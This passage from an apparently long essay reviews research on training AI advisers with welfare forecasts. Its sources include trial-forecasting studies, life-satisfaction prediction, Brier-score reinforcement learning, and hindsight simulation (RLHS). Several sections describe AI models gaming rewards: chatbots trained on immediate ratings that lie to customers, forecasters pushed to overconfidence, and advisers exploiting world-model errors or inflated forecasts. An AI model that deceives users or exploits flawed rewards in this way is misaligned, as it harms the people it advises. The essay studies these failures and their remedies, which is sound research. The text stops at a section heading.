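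Other philosophers have defended ordinary judgment. Tyler Cowen argued in 2006 that if the foreseeable benefit is large enough, such as saving a city from an attack, uncertainty about everything else is no reason to forgo it. This argument works against simple cluelessness but is less convincing in complex cases, where saving more people also has larger predictable effects on the future. David Thorstad and Mogensen defend rules of thumb that ignore the distant future, arguing that trying to calculate it may lead to worse decisions. A three-year check could be such a rule, though we could not confirm that it leads to better decisions in the very long run without knowledge of the distant future that we lack.

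Sylvester Kollin and colleagues (2025) more recently proposed bracketing, which means setting aside the people whose welfare we are clueless about and deciding by the effects on everyone else. In the home visits example, this would justify counting the pensioners' gain and leaving out the unborn. But the verdict can depend on how we group the consequences, such as by person or by period. Bracketing also means leaving out people we believe our choice will affect, perhaps enormously, because we can't tell whether it will help or hurt them. Anyone who accepts that can use a check that stops at a chosen date. Otherwise, we need a way to value what happens after that date, and no trial or forecast has provided one so far.

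## Predicting the effects with a model instead of waiting for them

Testing one pair of options in the friend's dilemma would take about 12,600 people and two years. Training needs scores for a great many choices, and running a trial like that for 100,000 of them would take 1.26 billion people. Shorter trials would need just as many people, and developers would have to rely on early outcomes to predict later ones. A model can forecast a trial's result in minutes, so developers could score every choice.

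### Levels, effects and rankings

A forecast of welfare can be about a level (how satisfied pensioners will be), an effect (how much more satisfied home visits will make them) or a ranking (whether visits will do more for them than cheaper buses). A model can be good at one of these and bad at another. Suppose three models forecast pensioners' average life satisfaction under each policy, with these invented results:

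| | No policy | Home visits | Cheaper buses | Effect of visits | Effect of buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.1 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Model A | 7.0 | 7.3 | 7.1 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Model B | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Model C | 6.0 | 6.9 | 6.3 | +0.9 | +0.3 |

Model A is off by a full point on every level but gets both effects exactly right, because its error is the same in each column and cancels when we subtract. Model B is within 0.2 points on every level, yet it would lead the city to pick the buses. Model C ranks the policies correctly but predicts benefits three times too large, so a city that relied on it might pay far too much for home visits.

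An outcome check compares options, so it needs predictions of their effects. A ranking is enough for choosing between two options that cost the same and carry no risk, but in cases like Jackson's three drugs, the size of the difference matters too. Accurate predictions of wellbeing levels are neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing options, although they are easier to test than predicted rankings or differences because any wellbeing survey provides the answers.

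### Forecasting the results of trials

The most direct evidence on effects comes from economics. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked language models to predict the results of studies, almost all of them randomised trials, from the plans researchers had registered beforehand. Claude Opus 5 wrote questions from the plans alone, such as how much a pricing scheme would change the probability that a shop visitor buys something, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them. This produced 14,103 questions, but the published papers answered only a minority in a form that Vivalt could match and convert into standard deviations. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

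Six models then forecast the answers without access to the internet. Each model faced only papers whose results had appeared after the end of its training data. For GPT-6 Astra, whose knowledge stops at the end of April 2026, that left 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 SD, so half its forecasts were closer than that. Vivalt also reports the mean squared error, which penalises large misses heavily:

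| Forecast | Mean squared error on the 21 papers |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| Zero every time | 0.040 |

Astra's squared error is about 39% lower than the error from always guessing the average effect in the other 20 papers. Vivalt made a harder comparison, with forecasts based on earlier trials of the same intervention and outcome, such as the effect of cash transfers on school enrolment. Those forecasts had a squared error of 0.095, but the effects in the older trials were also larger. After Vivalt rescaled them to match, the error fell to 0.035, and Astra's advantage was no longer statistically significant.

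Some of Astra's apparent error comes from the trials, whose results differ from the true effects by chance. Even a perfect forecast of the true effect would therefore show some error. On average, this adds the square of the trial's standard error to the forecast's squared error. Vivalt subtracted this amount for papers that gave enough information, which reduced Astra's squared error on those papers from 0.024 to about 0.015.

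We can use the corrected figure to compare a forecast with a trial. In SD units, the squared error of a trial with n people in each of two groups is about 2 ÷ n, so a forecast with a squared error of 0.0145 is about as accurate as a trial with 140 people per group. That is impressive for a forecast that costs almost nothing, though by the same calculation always predicting zero is as accurate as a trial with 52 people per group. Testing the friend's advice requires a much larger trial, with 6,300 people per group. Researchers can also make a trial more accurate by adding people, while asking Astra again yields nearly the same forecast.

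Even this accuracy leaves a lot of doubt about small effects. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, a 0.3-point gain from home visits is 0.15 SD, and the 0.1-point gain from good advice to the friend is 0.05 SD. Suppose the errors in forecasts of these effects followed a bell curve with a mean square of 0.0145. The forecasts would correctly rank home visits above doing nothing about 89% of the time, but would rank the better advice first only about 66% of the time. If we chose between visits and buses by forecasting each effect separately, both forecasts would add error. If those errors were independent and the true difference were 0.2 points, the forecasts would identify the better policy about 72% of the time.

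Real errors don't follow a bell curve. The square root of Astra's mean squared error is 0.146 SD, almost three times its median error, because a few papers with very poor forecasts account for much of the total. No single paper is responsible, since the mean squared error stays between 0.018 and 0.022 when any one paper is left out. A developer should therefore expect most forecasts to be better than the average suggests and a few to be much worse, which is dangerous if training favors the options that the model overrates.

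A model's uncertainty estimates give some indication of which forecasts are likely to be bad. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it 74.7% to 82.9% of the time, and for GPT-5.1, the oldest, 65.3%. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors, so developers could use them to decide which choices to test in real trials. The forecasts were also a little too spread out. When one of Astra's forecasts was 0.10 SD higher than another, the actual result was on average only 0.086 SD higher, so slightly reducing the spread would improve the forecasts.

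### Could the models have known the answers?

A model that had already read a trial's results would seem to predict them well. Publication dates don't rule this out, because researchers often present findings before the paper appears. Vivalt therefore searched for earlier disclosures in talks, conference abstracts, researchers' websites and the press, and dropped the whole paper if any of its results had come out too early. The models also had to report any result they remembered. They flagged none in the papers that Vivalt kept but flagged some in papers already excluded, which suggests that asking models what they remember can detect leaks.

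If a leak explained the models' success, the papers with the most accurate forecasts would be the most likely to have leaked. Vivalt therefore also removed those papers one at a time, up to about half the sample, and every model still beat the average of the remaining papers.

The plans contained some clues. Two studies, one of newspaper subscriptions in Brazil and one of nursing-home admissions, supplied 594 of Astra's 862 questions, and both plans described pilot results. The nursing-home plan included the pilot's racial differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points on three outcomes. Vivalt gives each paper equal weight in the squared error, so these two don't dominate it. Excluding the papers that had pilot findings raises Astra's error only from 0.021 to 0.023, compared with 0.038 for the average of the other papers, but it leaves just 251 questions.

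These checks make a large leak unlikely. The bigger problem for an outcome check is that few of the outcomes measured in the trials seem to concern wellbeing, so the headline accuracy mostly reflects predictions about other things. Vivalt doesn't count the wellbeing outcomes, but the titles of the 36 papers suggest that there are few. Most of the papers are about subjects such as job search, tutoring, taxes and prices. Only one is plainly about wellbeing, a trial of whether personal conversations with AI reduce loneliness, and it supplied 17 of the 1,459 questions (1.2%). Others may include a question about mood or life satisfaction, as a study of banning phones in schools could.

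The trials also came with detailed plans specifying the sample, the treatment and the measurements. Vivalt found that forecasts tended to be better when the plans were longer, although the pattern varied between models and types of plan. A person asking for advice about her job usually provides only a few sentences.

### Predicting how satisfied people are

Researchers have tested predictions of life satisfaction much more thoroughly, but they have mostly tested predictions of how satisfied people are, rather than how their satisfaction changes. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) used World Values Survey data on 64,000 people in 64 countries. They gave four language models each person's circumstances and attitudes, including income, health, education and sense of freedom, and asked how satisfied that person was with life.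 They also fitted ordinary regressions, which predict satisfaction from a weighted sum of the same kinds of information.

The regressions' predictions differed from people's actual ratings by an average of 1.37 points, compared with 1.57 to 1.80 for the language models. The regressions had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same survey, but any developer with survey data could train a regression the same way.

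All the methods, especially the language models, made their largest errors for people who rated their lives at 4 or below. A welfare measure should be most reliable for these people, since a prioritarian would give their gains extra weight and a city would want to find them first. The language models also made countries look too similar. After adjusting for people's circumstances, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the level in the United States to 1.0 above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the US level, even though the descriptions named each person's country.

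Some of the errors could change the advice an AI system learns to give. The models underestimated the importance of income and perceived freedom, and most overestimated that of education. They also predicted nearly the same benefit from income in poorer and richer countries, while in the survey the link was much steeper in the poorer ones. If developers treated these predictions as effects and trained an AI adviser on them, the adviser would learn to recommend too much schooling and too little extra income to people in Ethiopia. Even a perfect prediction of the survey would not show how a pay rise affects wellbeing, since good health may help people both earn money and enjoy life.

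Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models were relying on similarities between words. To test this, they gave the models fabricated research papers linking one invented experience, such as hearing unicorn voices, to higher life satisfaction and another, such as having a dinosaur companion, to lower satisfaction. Then they asked about intermediate descriptions that the papers had not mentioned. Three of the models changed their predictions smoothly as the wording moved from one experience to the other, and when the researchers swapped which experience was good, the predictions reversed. Claude 3.5 Haiku's predictions hardly changed. Relying on similar wording could cause errors in real cases, because "a weekly visit" and "a weekly call" are similar phrases but may have very different effects on a lonely pensioner.

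### What newer models have improved

Those four models are now old, and in September 2026 Powdthavee, one of the same researchers, tested six newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) used data on 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories to examine how much life satisfaction varies.

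Satisfaction varies widely among people with the same income rank, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points on average. The models' predictions varied much less. Their standard deviation was 24% too small for Gemini, 60% too small for GPT, and 53% to 59% too small for the other four models.

A forecast can be sound even if its spread is smaller than the real one. Suppose people's circumstances explain 30% of the variance in satisfaction, and the rest depends on temperament and luck that no survey records. The best single guesses for each person would then have a standard deviation √0.30, or about 55%, as large as the real one. The regressions in Powdthavee's study also compressed the spread. But anyone who used the guesses as a simulated population would get the wrong number of very unhappy people.

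The newer models reproduced much of the pattern within that spread. In the survey, satisfaction varies more among poor people than among most richer ones, and all six models reproduced this. They also got the average relationship with income roughly right. Each step up a ten-step income ladder went with 0.22 more points of satisfaction among real people and 0.24 to 0.28 more in the predictions. The earlier models showed a weak income pattern, but the 2025 study held people's other circumstances constant, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Powdthavee also doesn't report how far the predictions were from each person's rating, so we can't tell whether newer models match the regressions' error of 1.37.

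Powdthavee also ran an experiment that comes closer to predicting an effect. Claude Sonnet 5 received descriptions of 2,000 people, with only each person's income rank varied across all ten levels. The satisfaction it predicted rose by 0.15 points per rank. The model implies that changing a person's income rank would have this effect, but the survey can't confirm it because nobody in the survey had their income changed. Checking the prediction would take a trial of cash payments, and such trials exist. Comparing the prediction with their results would be more useful to an outcome check than another million survey responses.

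### Realistic answers can give the wrong effect

A model that imitates survey answers well enough might also get effects right, since an effect is the difference between two averages. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this on an experiment that had compared 11 ways of changing beliefs and behaviour about the climate among 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three language models simulated each participant, with or without the message that the person had received, so Li and Ji could measure the errors in both the answers and the effects.

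| | Average error in people's answers (0–100 scale) | Average error in effects |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Two regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models' answers were almost as accurate as the regressions', but their errors in estimating effects were twice as large. Their estimates of effects were hardly better in countries where their simulated answers were more realistic, with a correlation of just 0.10 between the two kinds of error.

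Li and Ji then chose a prompt as a developer without trial results would, by how well it reproduced the answers of people who had received no message. The chosen prompt, which showed the model the answers of six similar people, increased the errors in predicted effects in eight of nine tests. For one model, the error in the predicted effect on people's actions, measured by a task that led to tree planting, rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. Another prompt, which made the model reason from values to beliefs to behaviour, made the predicted effects more accurate in eight of nine tests, but a developer looking only at how realistic the answers were would not have consistently preferred it.

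The errors arose partly because the models overestimated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. Among the real participants, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with action, at 0.11. The correlation was 0.39 in one model's simulations and reached 0.75 under the prompt about values. A model of welfare could make a similar mistake by predicting that a policy will make people happier because they approve of it.

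The study used small, old models and did not measure wellbeing, so we can't infer much from its figures about what Astra can do. Vivalt also asked models for the effect directly instead of simulating each person. But the study shows that a model's good match with existing data is weak evidence that it predicts effects well. The sepsis model that predicted mortality almost perfectly had the same problem. A developer who wants to use a world model for outcome checks has to test it against trials.

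Rankings also need their own tests. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska et al., 2026) reviews attempts to replace participants with language models. In the largest attempt, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects from 156 published studies, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where real people had shown none. Such a model would often rank one policy above another when the two are equally good. It might do worst on the choices that matter most morally, because the success rate in the same comparison fell from 77% to 42% on sensitive topics such as race and gender.

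### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Developers can train a forecaster instead of taking a language model as it is. They ask it for the probability of an event, wait to see whether the event happens, and reward it according to how close it was. The usual score is the Brier score:

score = (p − y)²

p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better, so the reward is the negative of the score.

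To see what this encourages, suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)². Otherwise the score is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on what the forecaster states, and the term before it is smallest when p equals q. The forecaster does best by stating the probability it believes. If it thinks home visits have a 70% chance of beating cheaper buses in a trial, its options look like this:

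| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The last column shows why the squaring matters. If developers scored forecasts by the plain distance between p and y, the forecaster would do best by claiming to be certain.

Squared error works the same way for the size of an effect. If a trial's estimate is unbiased, the expected squared error of a forecast is its squared distance from the true effect plus the variance of the estimate. That variance doesn't depend on the forecast, so forecasting the true effect still gives the lowest expected error when trials are noisy, although a learner needs more trials.

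### Training on what happened

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used the Brier score to train a fairly small language model (14 billion parameters) to forecast events. The questions came from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, and the model also saw news headlines from before the date of each forecast. The first runs used 10,000 questions, and later runs added 100,000 generated by a program. The model saw the questions in date order and only once each, because repeating them taught it the answers instead of how to forecast.

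The model became overconfident under GRPO, which divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Nearly 40% of the resulting forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. A small example shows how the division can do this. Suppose an event has a true probability of 90%, and half the model's answers say 90% while the other half say 100%. If the event happens, the answers of 100% are slightly better, and if it doesn't, they are much worse:

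| | Event happens (90%) | Event doesn't happen (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of saying 100%, without division | +0.005 | −0.095 | −0.005 |
| Advantage of saying 100%, with division | +1 | −1 | +0.8 |

Without dividing by the standard deviation, a rare but large penalty outweighs the many small gains, so the model learns to predict 90%. The division makes the gains and the penalty the same size, and the model learns to predict 100%. A scoring rule that rewards honest predictions can therefore reward dishonest ones once the training algorithm applies this division. Turtel and colleagues removed the division in one version and used a different algorithm, ReMax, in another.

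On 1,265 new questions, the average of seven forecasts from the ReMax model had a Brier score of 0.190, where lower is better. The same model before training scored 0.215, and OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. Polymarket's prices were clearly better than the models, at 0.151. Models have improved since then. Vivalt cites a July 2026 report in which the Forecasting Research Institute said that AI has probably matched superforecasters, forecasters with an outstanding record, on a benchmark of forecasting questions.

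*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a daily routine with live questions. Each day, its system collects about 2,000 yes-or-no questions from 72 websites and can cut them down to a balanced set of 500. One question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F on a particular day. In the evening, the model searches the web and gives its probabilities, and the system stores everything the model did. The next evening, the system looks up the answers, fills in the rewards and updates the model. Three open models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds. The answers can't have leaked into a model's training data, because nobody knows them when the model makes its forecasts.

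Moral choices would fit this routine badly. The temperature in Dallas is a level that anyone can look up by the next evening, but no one can look up the effect of home visits unless someone runs a trial. Conditional questions, such as whether pensioners' average satisfaction will exceed 6.5 if their city pays for visits, would not show that effect either. They can be answered only in cities that choose to pay, and those cities may have more money or lonelier pensioners.

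If a coin toss decided which cities paid for visits, the answers would show the effect of the visits, but that would require running a trial. Turtel and colleagues had 110,000 questions about events, while Vivalt's search for suitable new studies yielded 36 papers. Developers could add older trials, although their results may already be in a model's training data. Training on everyday events might also make a model better at predicting effects, but neither Turtel's study nor Han's tested this.

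### Trials that use forecasts

Forecasts can also make a trial more precise without replacing it. Hullman and colleagues describe a method called prediction-powered inference, which combines a small sample of real answers with a large number of predicted ones:

estimate = average real answer − λ × (average prediction for the people surveyed − average prediction for everyone else)

Suppose a city surveys 500 randomly chosen pensioners who received visits, and their average life satisfaction is 6.4. A model predicts an average of 7.0 for these 500 and 6.8 for 20,000 others from the same population, assuming they received visits too. The model's predictions are too high, but they also suggest that the 500 happen to be 0.2 points more satisfied than the others. The estimate becomes 6.4 − 0.2, or 6.2, with λ set to 1, and 6.3 with λ set to 0.5. The city can make the same kind of estimate for pensioners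 without visits and subtract it from this one to get the effect of the visits.

If the model's predictions are all too high by the same amount, the estimate doesn't change, because both predicted averages rise equally. If the 500 are a random sample and the model wasn't trained on their answers, the two predicted averages differ only by chance, so the correction is zero on average however bad the model is. A bad model could still add noise, so statisticians choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For a useless model, λ would be close to zero, which leaves the ordinary survey average.

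The gain depends on how well the model predicts differences between people. If the correlation between predictions and real answers is r, and there are many more predictions than answers, the method multiplies the effective sample size by about

1 ÷ (1 − r²)

So far the gains have been small. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 predictions to 10,000 people's decisions in moral dilemmas helped as much as adding at most 1,275 people, or about 13%. In tests on two social surveys, the gain was up to 14%. Those figures correspond to a correlation of about 0.35 between predictions and outcomes. With that correlation, the trial of the friend's advice would need about 11,000 people instead of 12,600. With a correlation of 0.7, it would need about 6,400.

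Level predictions are useful here, even though they are poor evidence about effects, because the model only has to predict who tends to be satisfied. Random assignment makes the comparison between policies fair. Given the results of Pataranutaporn and colleagues, an ordinary regression might predict satisfaction better than a language model, and a person's own rating before the trial may be the best predictor. Luettgau and colleagues used such ratings to gain precision in their trial of AI advice.

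This method corrects an average only for the people and policies in a trial. Most of the choices in a training run would involve policies that nobody has tried, so the trainer would have only the model's forecast and whatever the model's record on other trials suggests about its likely error.

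## Turning predicted welfare into a training reward

A developer with a forecast of welfare still has to decide where to use it in training. Most chatbots learn partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers and pick the one they prefer, a reward model learns to predict their picks, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. People usually pick straight after reading the answers, before they have acted on either. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose asking them once they know how things turned out. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, uses a world model to simulate the outcomes, because waiting for real ones would be slow and sometimes cruel.

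### Rating the advice after the outcome

Liang and colleagues tried the method in an imaginary shop. A customer wants, say, the cheapest television with 8K resolution, and the shop has three televisions. The chatbot can see a table of each one's price and eight of its features, with some entries marked as unspecified. The customer can't see the table and has to ask. Each training example then has four steps:

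1. The chatbot advises the customer.
2. A larger language model, playing the customer, buys one of the televisions or leaves without one.
3. A world model, here the same larger model, supplies the outcome, such as whether the television turned out to have 8K resolution.
4. The simulated customer compares this visit with a visit to another shop's chatbot and picks the better service.

Ordinary RLHF skips the third step, so the customer picks while still believing both sales pitches. Liang and colleagues generated 10,000 training comparisons each for the shop and two similar settings, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, and used them to train two small open models.

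### Why false hopes earn nothing

The argument for the method compares two ways of valuing a conversation. Let U be the person's utility after the conversation ends:

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on measure how well things go in each period, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later periods. Let EU(s, z) be the average U we should expect if the world is in state s and the person leaves the conversation in state of mind z. Then

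foresight value = average of EU(s, z) over the states s that the person now thinks likely

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z) over the states s that the world model thinks likely

The state of mind z appears in both because it determines what the person does next. In the foresight value, z also determines what the person expects to happen, and a chatbot can change those expectations just by talking.

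Suppose one television is for sale, with a 10% chance of having 8K resolution. Buying it is worth +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving without it is worth 0.

| What the chatbot tells the customer | What the customer does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| It probably isn't 8K | Leaves | 0 | 0 |
| It is definitely 8K | Buys it | +1 | −0.8 |

Training on foresight rewards the lie with 1 point, while training on hindsight penalises it by 0.8 points because the television the customer buys is the wrong one nine times out of ten.

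This works only if the conversation can't influence the world model. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt, so that nothing the chatbot says can sway the predicted outcome, even when the world model is inaccurate. In one test, they replaced the large world model with the small model they were training. Average utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, compared with −0.71 for training on immediate feedback, on a scale where 1 is the best possible purchase.

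With moral advice, it is harder to keep the conversation out of the forecast. A television has the same resolution whatever the chatbot claims, but if an adviser tells the friend that resigning will transform her life, she may start her new job with more confidence, or be more disappointed by it. A world model would miss these real effects of the advice without access to the conversation, but with access, the same rhetoric may bias its forecast. A developer could give the model only a neutral summary of what the adviser recommended and what the person decided, which would protect the forecast from the rhetoric but leave out any effect of how the adviser phrased the advice.

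### The study with 200 shoppers

Liang and colleagues calculated a utility for each customer. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase fails the requirement. Otherwise, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest costs $1,438 gets 0.77.

In simulations, training on immediate feedback produced chatbots that customers rated highly but would have been better off avoiding. One had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but a utility of −0.71. Hindsight training lowered the rating to 0.41 and raised utility to 0.18.

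The researchers then recruited 200 people online and gave each of them one shopping task. Half used a chatbot trained with RLHF and half used one trained with hindsight. People rated the service, and those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and the buyers chose whether to keep or return their purchase.

| | RLHF | Hindsight training |
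|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before people knew the outcome, they liked the two chatbots about equally. A developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that gave better advice. Hindsight training also seems to have improved honesty more generally, since one of the models trained in the shop made up fewer things on unrelated tests.

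The study is good evidence that immediate ratings can hide bad advice, but much weaker evidence about welfare, because nobody took a television home and the median participant finished in just under five minutes. The researchers also told each person what to want. Utility depended only on whether the purchase met that requirement and on the price, which left no room for dispute about what makes a life go well. RLHS can train a model on a utility that someone has already defined, but for the friend's job or the pensioners' loneliness, defining it is a large part of the problem.

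One failure would matter even if people agreed on how to measure welfare. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot said only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and never learned that the cheaper model would have saved $180. Because the racks were adjustable, nothing in the outcome revealed a problem, and the researchers' formula still gave the purchase a score of 0.81.

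In Liang and colleagues' experiments, the simulated customers learned only about the product they had bought, so the counterfactual was missing here too. Similarly, someone who follows bad advice to stay in a dull job may be fairly content and never learn how much better the alternative would have been. They also tested "oracle" hindsight, which reveals the other products too. This is easy in a simulated shop, but for a career it would require a second forecast, of the life the person didn't choose.

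The method also has to stop simulating at some point. Liang and colleagues prove that if simulated customers see N periods of consequences, the error in comparing two policies is at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest r − lowest r) ÷ (1 − γ)

A longer simulation can therefore make the comparison as accurate as we like. Suppose r is life satisfaction from 0 to 10, counted yearly, and γ is 0.95. The error could be as large as about 163 points after three simulated years, and still 15 after 50. These are worst cases, and later effects are usually far smaller. But the guarantee depends on discounting. As γ approaches 1, the bound on the error grows without limit, so the proof guarantees nothing for anyone who counts later welfare in full.

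### Better simulated users, and real ones

Several projects in 2026 have worked on the simulated user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compares assistants that practised on simulated users with one that learned from single replies. The assistant that practised on a language model merely playing the part of a user matched the single-reply assistant only when similar role-players also served as the test users, apparently because it had learned to suit role-players. An assistant that practised on a more human-like simulator did better than the single-reply assistant with every simulated user in the test.

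Simulated users are also trained models, and their training can leave them with faults. *OdysSim* (2026) describes a simulator of human behaviour that its designers trained by reinforcement learning on 23 benchmarks, with language models judging some of the tasks. If those judges have odd preferences, the simulated user may learn them and pass them on to the assistant.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) takes the assistant's reward directly from the simulated user instead of from a separate AI judge. This used less computing power and produced assistants whose answers met more of the 10 to 12 requirements on each task's checklist. The checklist score doesn't depend on what a user might do with the answer or how that might turn out.

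Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call on companies to offer an optional chatbot mode optimised for long-term wellbeing. Instead of relying on predictions, they suggest asking real people follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. Developers could at first use the answers only to evaluate the chatbot, then train on them if they prove reliable.

The most direct way to train on such answers is to compare whole conversations by how people feel about them later, for instance by how much they regret what they did. But these comparisons are noisy. In the friend's dilemma, the better advice comes out ahead in only 51.4% of them, so finding out which of two recommendations is better would take about 10,000 pairs of people.

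Anderson and colleagues also describe signals that are easier to obtain. Developers could score each reply for habits that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping someone live with uncertainty instead of rushing to resolve it. Researchers would first have to show that rewarding those habits improves people's lives. Alternatively, developers could train a model to forecast the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation, and reward each message for how much it changes the forecast.

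Potential-based shaping makes it safer to reward the adviser for raising predicted welfare. Suppose the model first forecasts that the friend's life satisfaction in two years will be 6.0. An enthusiastic message from the adviser raises the forecast to 6.4, so that message earns +0.4. Two years later she reports 6.1, and the final step earns 6.1 − 6.4, or −0.3. The total is +0.1, the reported outcome minus the opening forecast. Errors in the intermediate forecasts cancel out, so the adviser loses any reward it gained by inflating them. If the developer skips the follow-up and treats the 6.4 forecast as final, the adviser keeps the whole 0.4.

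Follow-ups may intrude on people's privacy, and the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Anderson and colleagues accept this but point out that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which also affect people's lives and which nobody audits. That is a fair criticism of current practice, but the follow-ups are still noisy. Denton, Davani and colleagues add in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) that long-term studies rarely influence training, because the evidence usually arrives after developers have built the model.

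### The best-looking of a hundred options

Given these costs, most of the reward would have to come from forecasts. RLHS removes the incentive to mislead the customer, but the adviser can still earn reward from the world model's mistakes. If the model overestimates how much people benefit from moving to the coast, training will make the adviser recommend the move more often, even if it uses no rhetoric to persuade the customer.

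A system that picks the option with the highest forecast will tend to pick one that is overestimated, even when the forecasts are right on average. Suppose 100 options are equally good, and each forecast has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.12 SD of life satisfaction, roughly the size of GPT-6 Astra's errors in Vivalt's study after allowing for noise in the trials. The option with the highest forecast will tend to have a large positive error.

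| Equally good options to choose from | Average overestimate for the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 SD |
| 10 | 0.18 SD |
| 100 | 0.30 SD |
| 1,000 | 0.39 SD |

With 100 options, the one predicted to be best appears about 0.30 standard deviations better than it is. On a 0–10 scale with a standard deviation of 2 points, that is an overestimate of 0.6 points, twice the expected gain from home visits.

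Forecasts are still useful when some options really are better than others. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.05 SD. The best-looking of 100 options will then have an average forecast of 0.33 SD and an average true effect of about 0.05 SD. That is only a seventh of the forecast, but it is better than picking an option at random, which would average zero. With perfect forecasts, the chosen option would have an average true effect of about 0.13 SD.

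The danger is greater when the model predicts the effects of some options less accurately than others. Suppose 90 of the 100 options are familiar policies, all equally good, with forecast errors of 0.05 SD. The other 10 are unfamiliar and worse by 0.2 SD, with forecast errors of 0.30 SD. An unfamiliar option would have the highest forecast nearly four times out of five. Training would then favour harmful options because their effects are harder to predict.

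### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty:

score = forecast − k × typical error

If k is 1 in the last example, an unfamiliar option wins only about a quarter of the time, and if k is 2, about 3% of the time. But the penalty also holds back good new ideas. A city that used this rule with k at 2 would rarely try anything new, and even an unfamiliar option that really was better than the familiar ones by 0.3 SD would beat them only about one time in seven.

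A less crude method shrinks each forecast according to its noise, using the same formula as for forecasts decades ahead. If true effects typically have a standard deviation of 0.05 SD, the formula keeps half of the forecast for a familiar option and less than 3% for an unfamiliar one. Both methods require knowing how large the errors are. The uncertainty estimates from Vivalt's models were fairly accurate for ordinary trials, but training will push a learner toward cases where the forecast is wrong and its estimated uncertainty is low, which neither a penalty nor shrinkage would catch.

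Another remedy is to try the winning options on real people. This requires new data, because the forecasts used to choose an option can't also be used to test it. Detecting a true effect of 0.30 SD takes about 175 people in each of two groups, so a trial of that size would usually reveal when an option's entire apparent gain was illusory.

A developer who only wants to know how much the winners are overrated on average can use much smaller trials. A single trial with 20 people per group would reveal almost nothing, but 100 such trials, with 4,000 people in total, would give the average effect to within about 0.06 SD. The small trials wouldn't show which options were bad, though, and once the developer corrects the model and trains again, the learner will find new options that the model overrates. Each round of checking takes as long as the horizon, so five rounds would take a decade for the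 friend's dilemma.

Developers can also limit how hard the system optimises. The simplest way is to give it fewer options, since choosing among 10 instead of 100 reduces the overestimate from 0.30 to 0.18 SD. The usual method in language models is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

objective = reward − β × log(new probability of the answer ÷ original probability)

If training finds the best balance between the two terms, each answer's new probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(reward ÷ β). Suppose the original model recommends an overrated option 1% of the time, and the forecast for that option is 0.30 SD higher than the forecast for every other option. Training raises that 1% to about 17% if β is 0.1, but only to 2.7% if β is 0.3.

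An option that truly is 0.30 SD better would rise by as much, because the penalty applies equally to real gains and errors. The penalty can also fail to prevent the damage. Liang and colleagues describe a penalty of this kind as part of their training objective, and the chatbot trained on immediate feedback still ended up with a utility of −0.71. The penalty helps most when the original model is already sensible and the reward is only slightly wrong.

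### When the learner can influence the measure

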